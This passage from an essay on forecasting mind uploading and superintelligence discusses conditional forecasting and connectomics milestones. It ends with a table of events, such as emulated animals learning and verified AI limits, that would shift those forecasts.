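Someone who cares mostly about the far future may be right that their own time would do more good spent on AI control than on cameras. But a parliament can pass laws on both, so this doesn't give it a reason to ignore cameras. The case for acting on today's problems also gets stronger if advanced AI comes late. *Preparing despite uncertainty* argues that some of the pressures behind challenges usually associated with an intelligence explosion, including concentrated power, are already visible with current AI.

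### Events that should change the forecast

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method in which experts look for questions whose answers would most inform their forecast of a larger, more distant question. A good question has an uncertain answer, and the forecast should differ a lot depending on that answer.

The forecasts that would follow success and failure, weighted by the probability of each, must also average to the present forecast. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that somebody builds a mouse emulation that keeps learning for months before human-level AI arrives, and that this would raise the chance of an upload within 20 years from 61 to 80 percent. If nobody does, the estimate should fall to about 56 percent, because 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 56 ≈ 61. It would be inconsistent to raise the estimate after a success without lowering it after a failure.

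The most informative development for uploading would be an emulated animal that learns, because update rules are the largest unknown. In September 2026 Google Research described a map of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain. Researchers had combined the map with other data to produce the most complete mechanistic model so far of learning in a vertebrate brain, but the model covers only one circuit. A stronger test would be to teach living fish larvae something new and see whether an emulation of a whole larva learns it at the same rate without having been tuned on that task.

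A completed mouse connectome would be less informative about uploading than it sounds, since scientists have had the worm's for 40 years. The New York Times (2025) reports that more than 100 scientists worked to record and map a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which produced 1.6 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain of 500 cubic millimetres would produce about 800 petabytes. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* recommends mapping a whole mouse brain as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, or 2033 to 2038 counting from 2023.

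E11 Bio (2024), which is developing a method to automate proofreading, estimates that people would need 7 to 15 years to proofread a map of a whole mouse brain. Finishing the map by 2032 would therefore suggest that software had taken over most of that work and that the cost of mapping a human brain was falling quickly. If the map were still far from complete in 2040 despite steady funding, the forecast for uploading should move later.

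| Event | What should change |
|---|---|
| An emulated fish or fly learns new tasks as the real animal does | Uploading sooner, by a lot |
| Researchers complete a mouse connectome with little human proofreading | Uploading slightly sooner |
| Good wiring and protein maps exist, but emulations still fail | Uploading later |
| Several AI generations arrive ever faster without a matching increase in chips | Superintelligence sooner, and uploading with it |
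| Rival countries verify a limit on AI, and it survives a change of government | Superintelligence later, and uploading probably later too |
| An emulation runs on a few dozen chips and stays faithful for months | Mass uploading more likely |
| A major government lets AI give military orders without human approval | AI more likely to make most decisions, and limits on power more urgent |
| A court applies an existing privacy right to a digital mind | Earlier rules more likely to leave a trace |

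News from brain research should hardly change the 53 percent estimate, because it doesn't depend on uploading. An emulated mouse that can learn would be a huge achievement for neuroscience, but someone deciding what to do about surveillance would learn more from finding out who can give orders to a government's AI and whether anyone else can refuse to carry them out.
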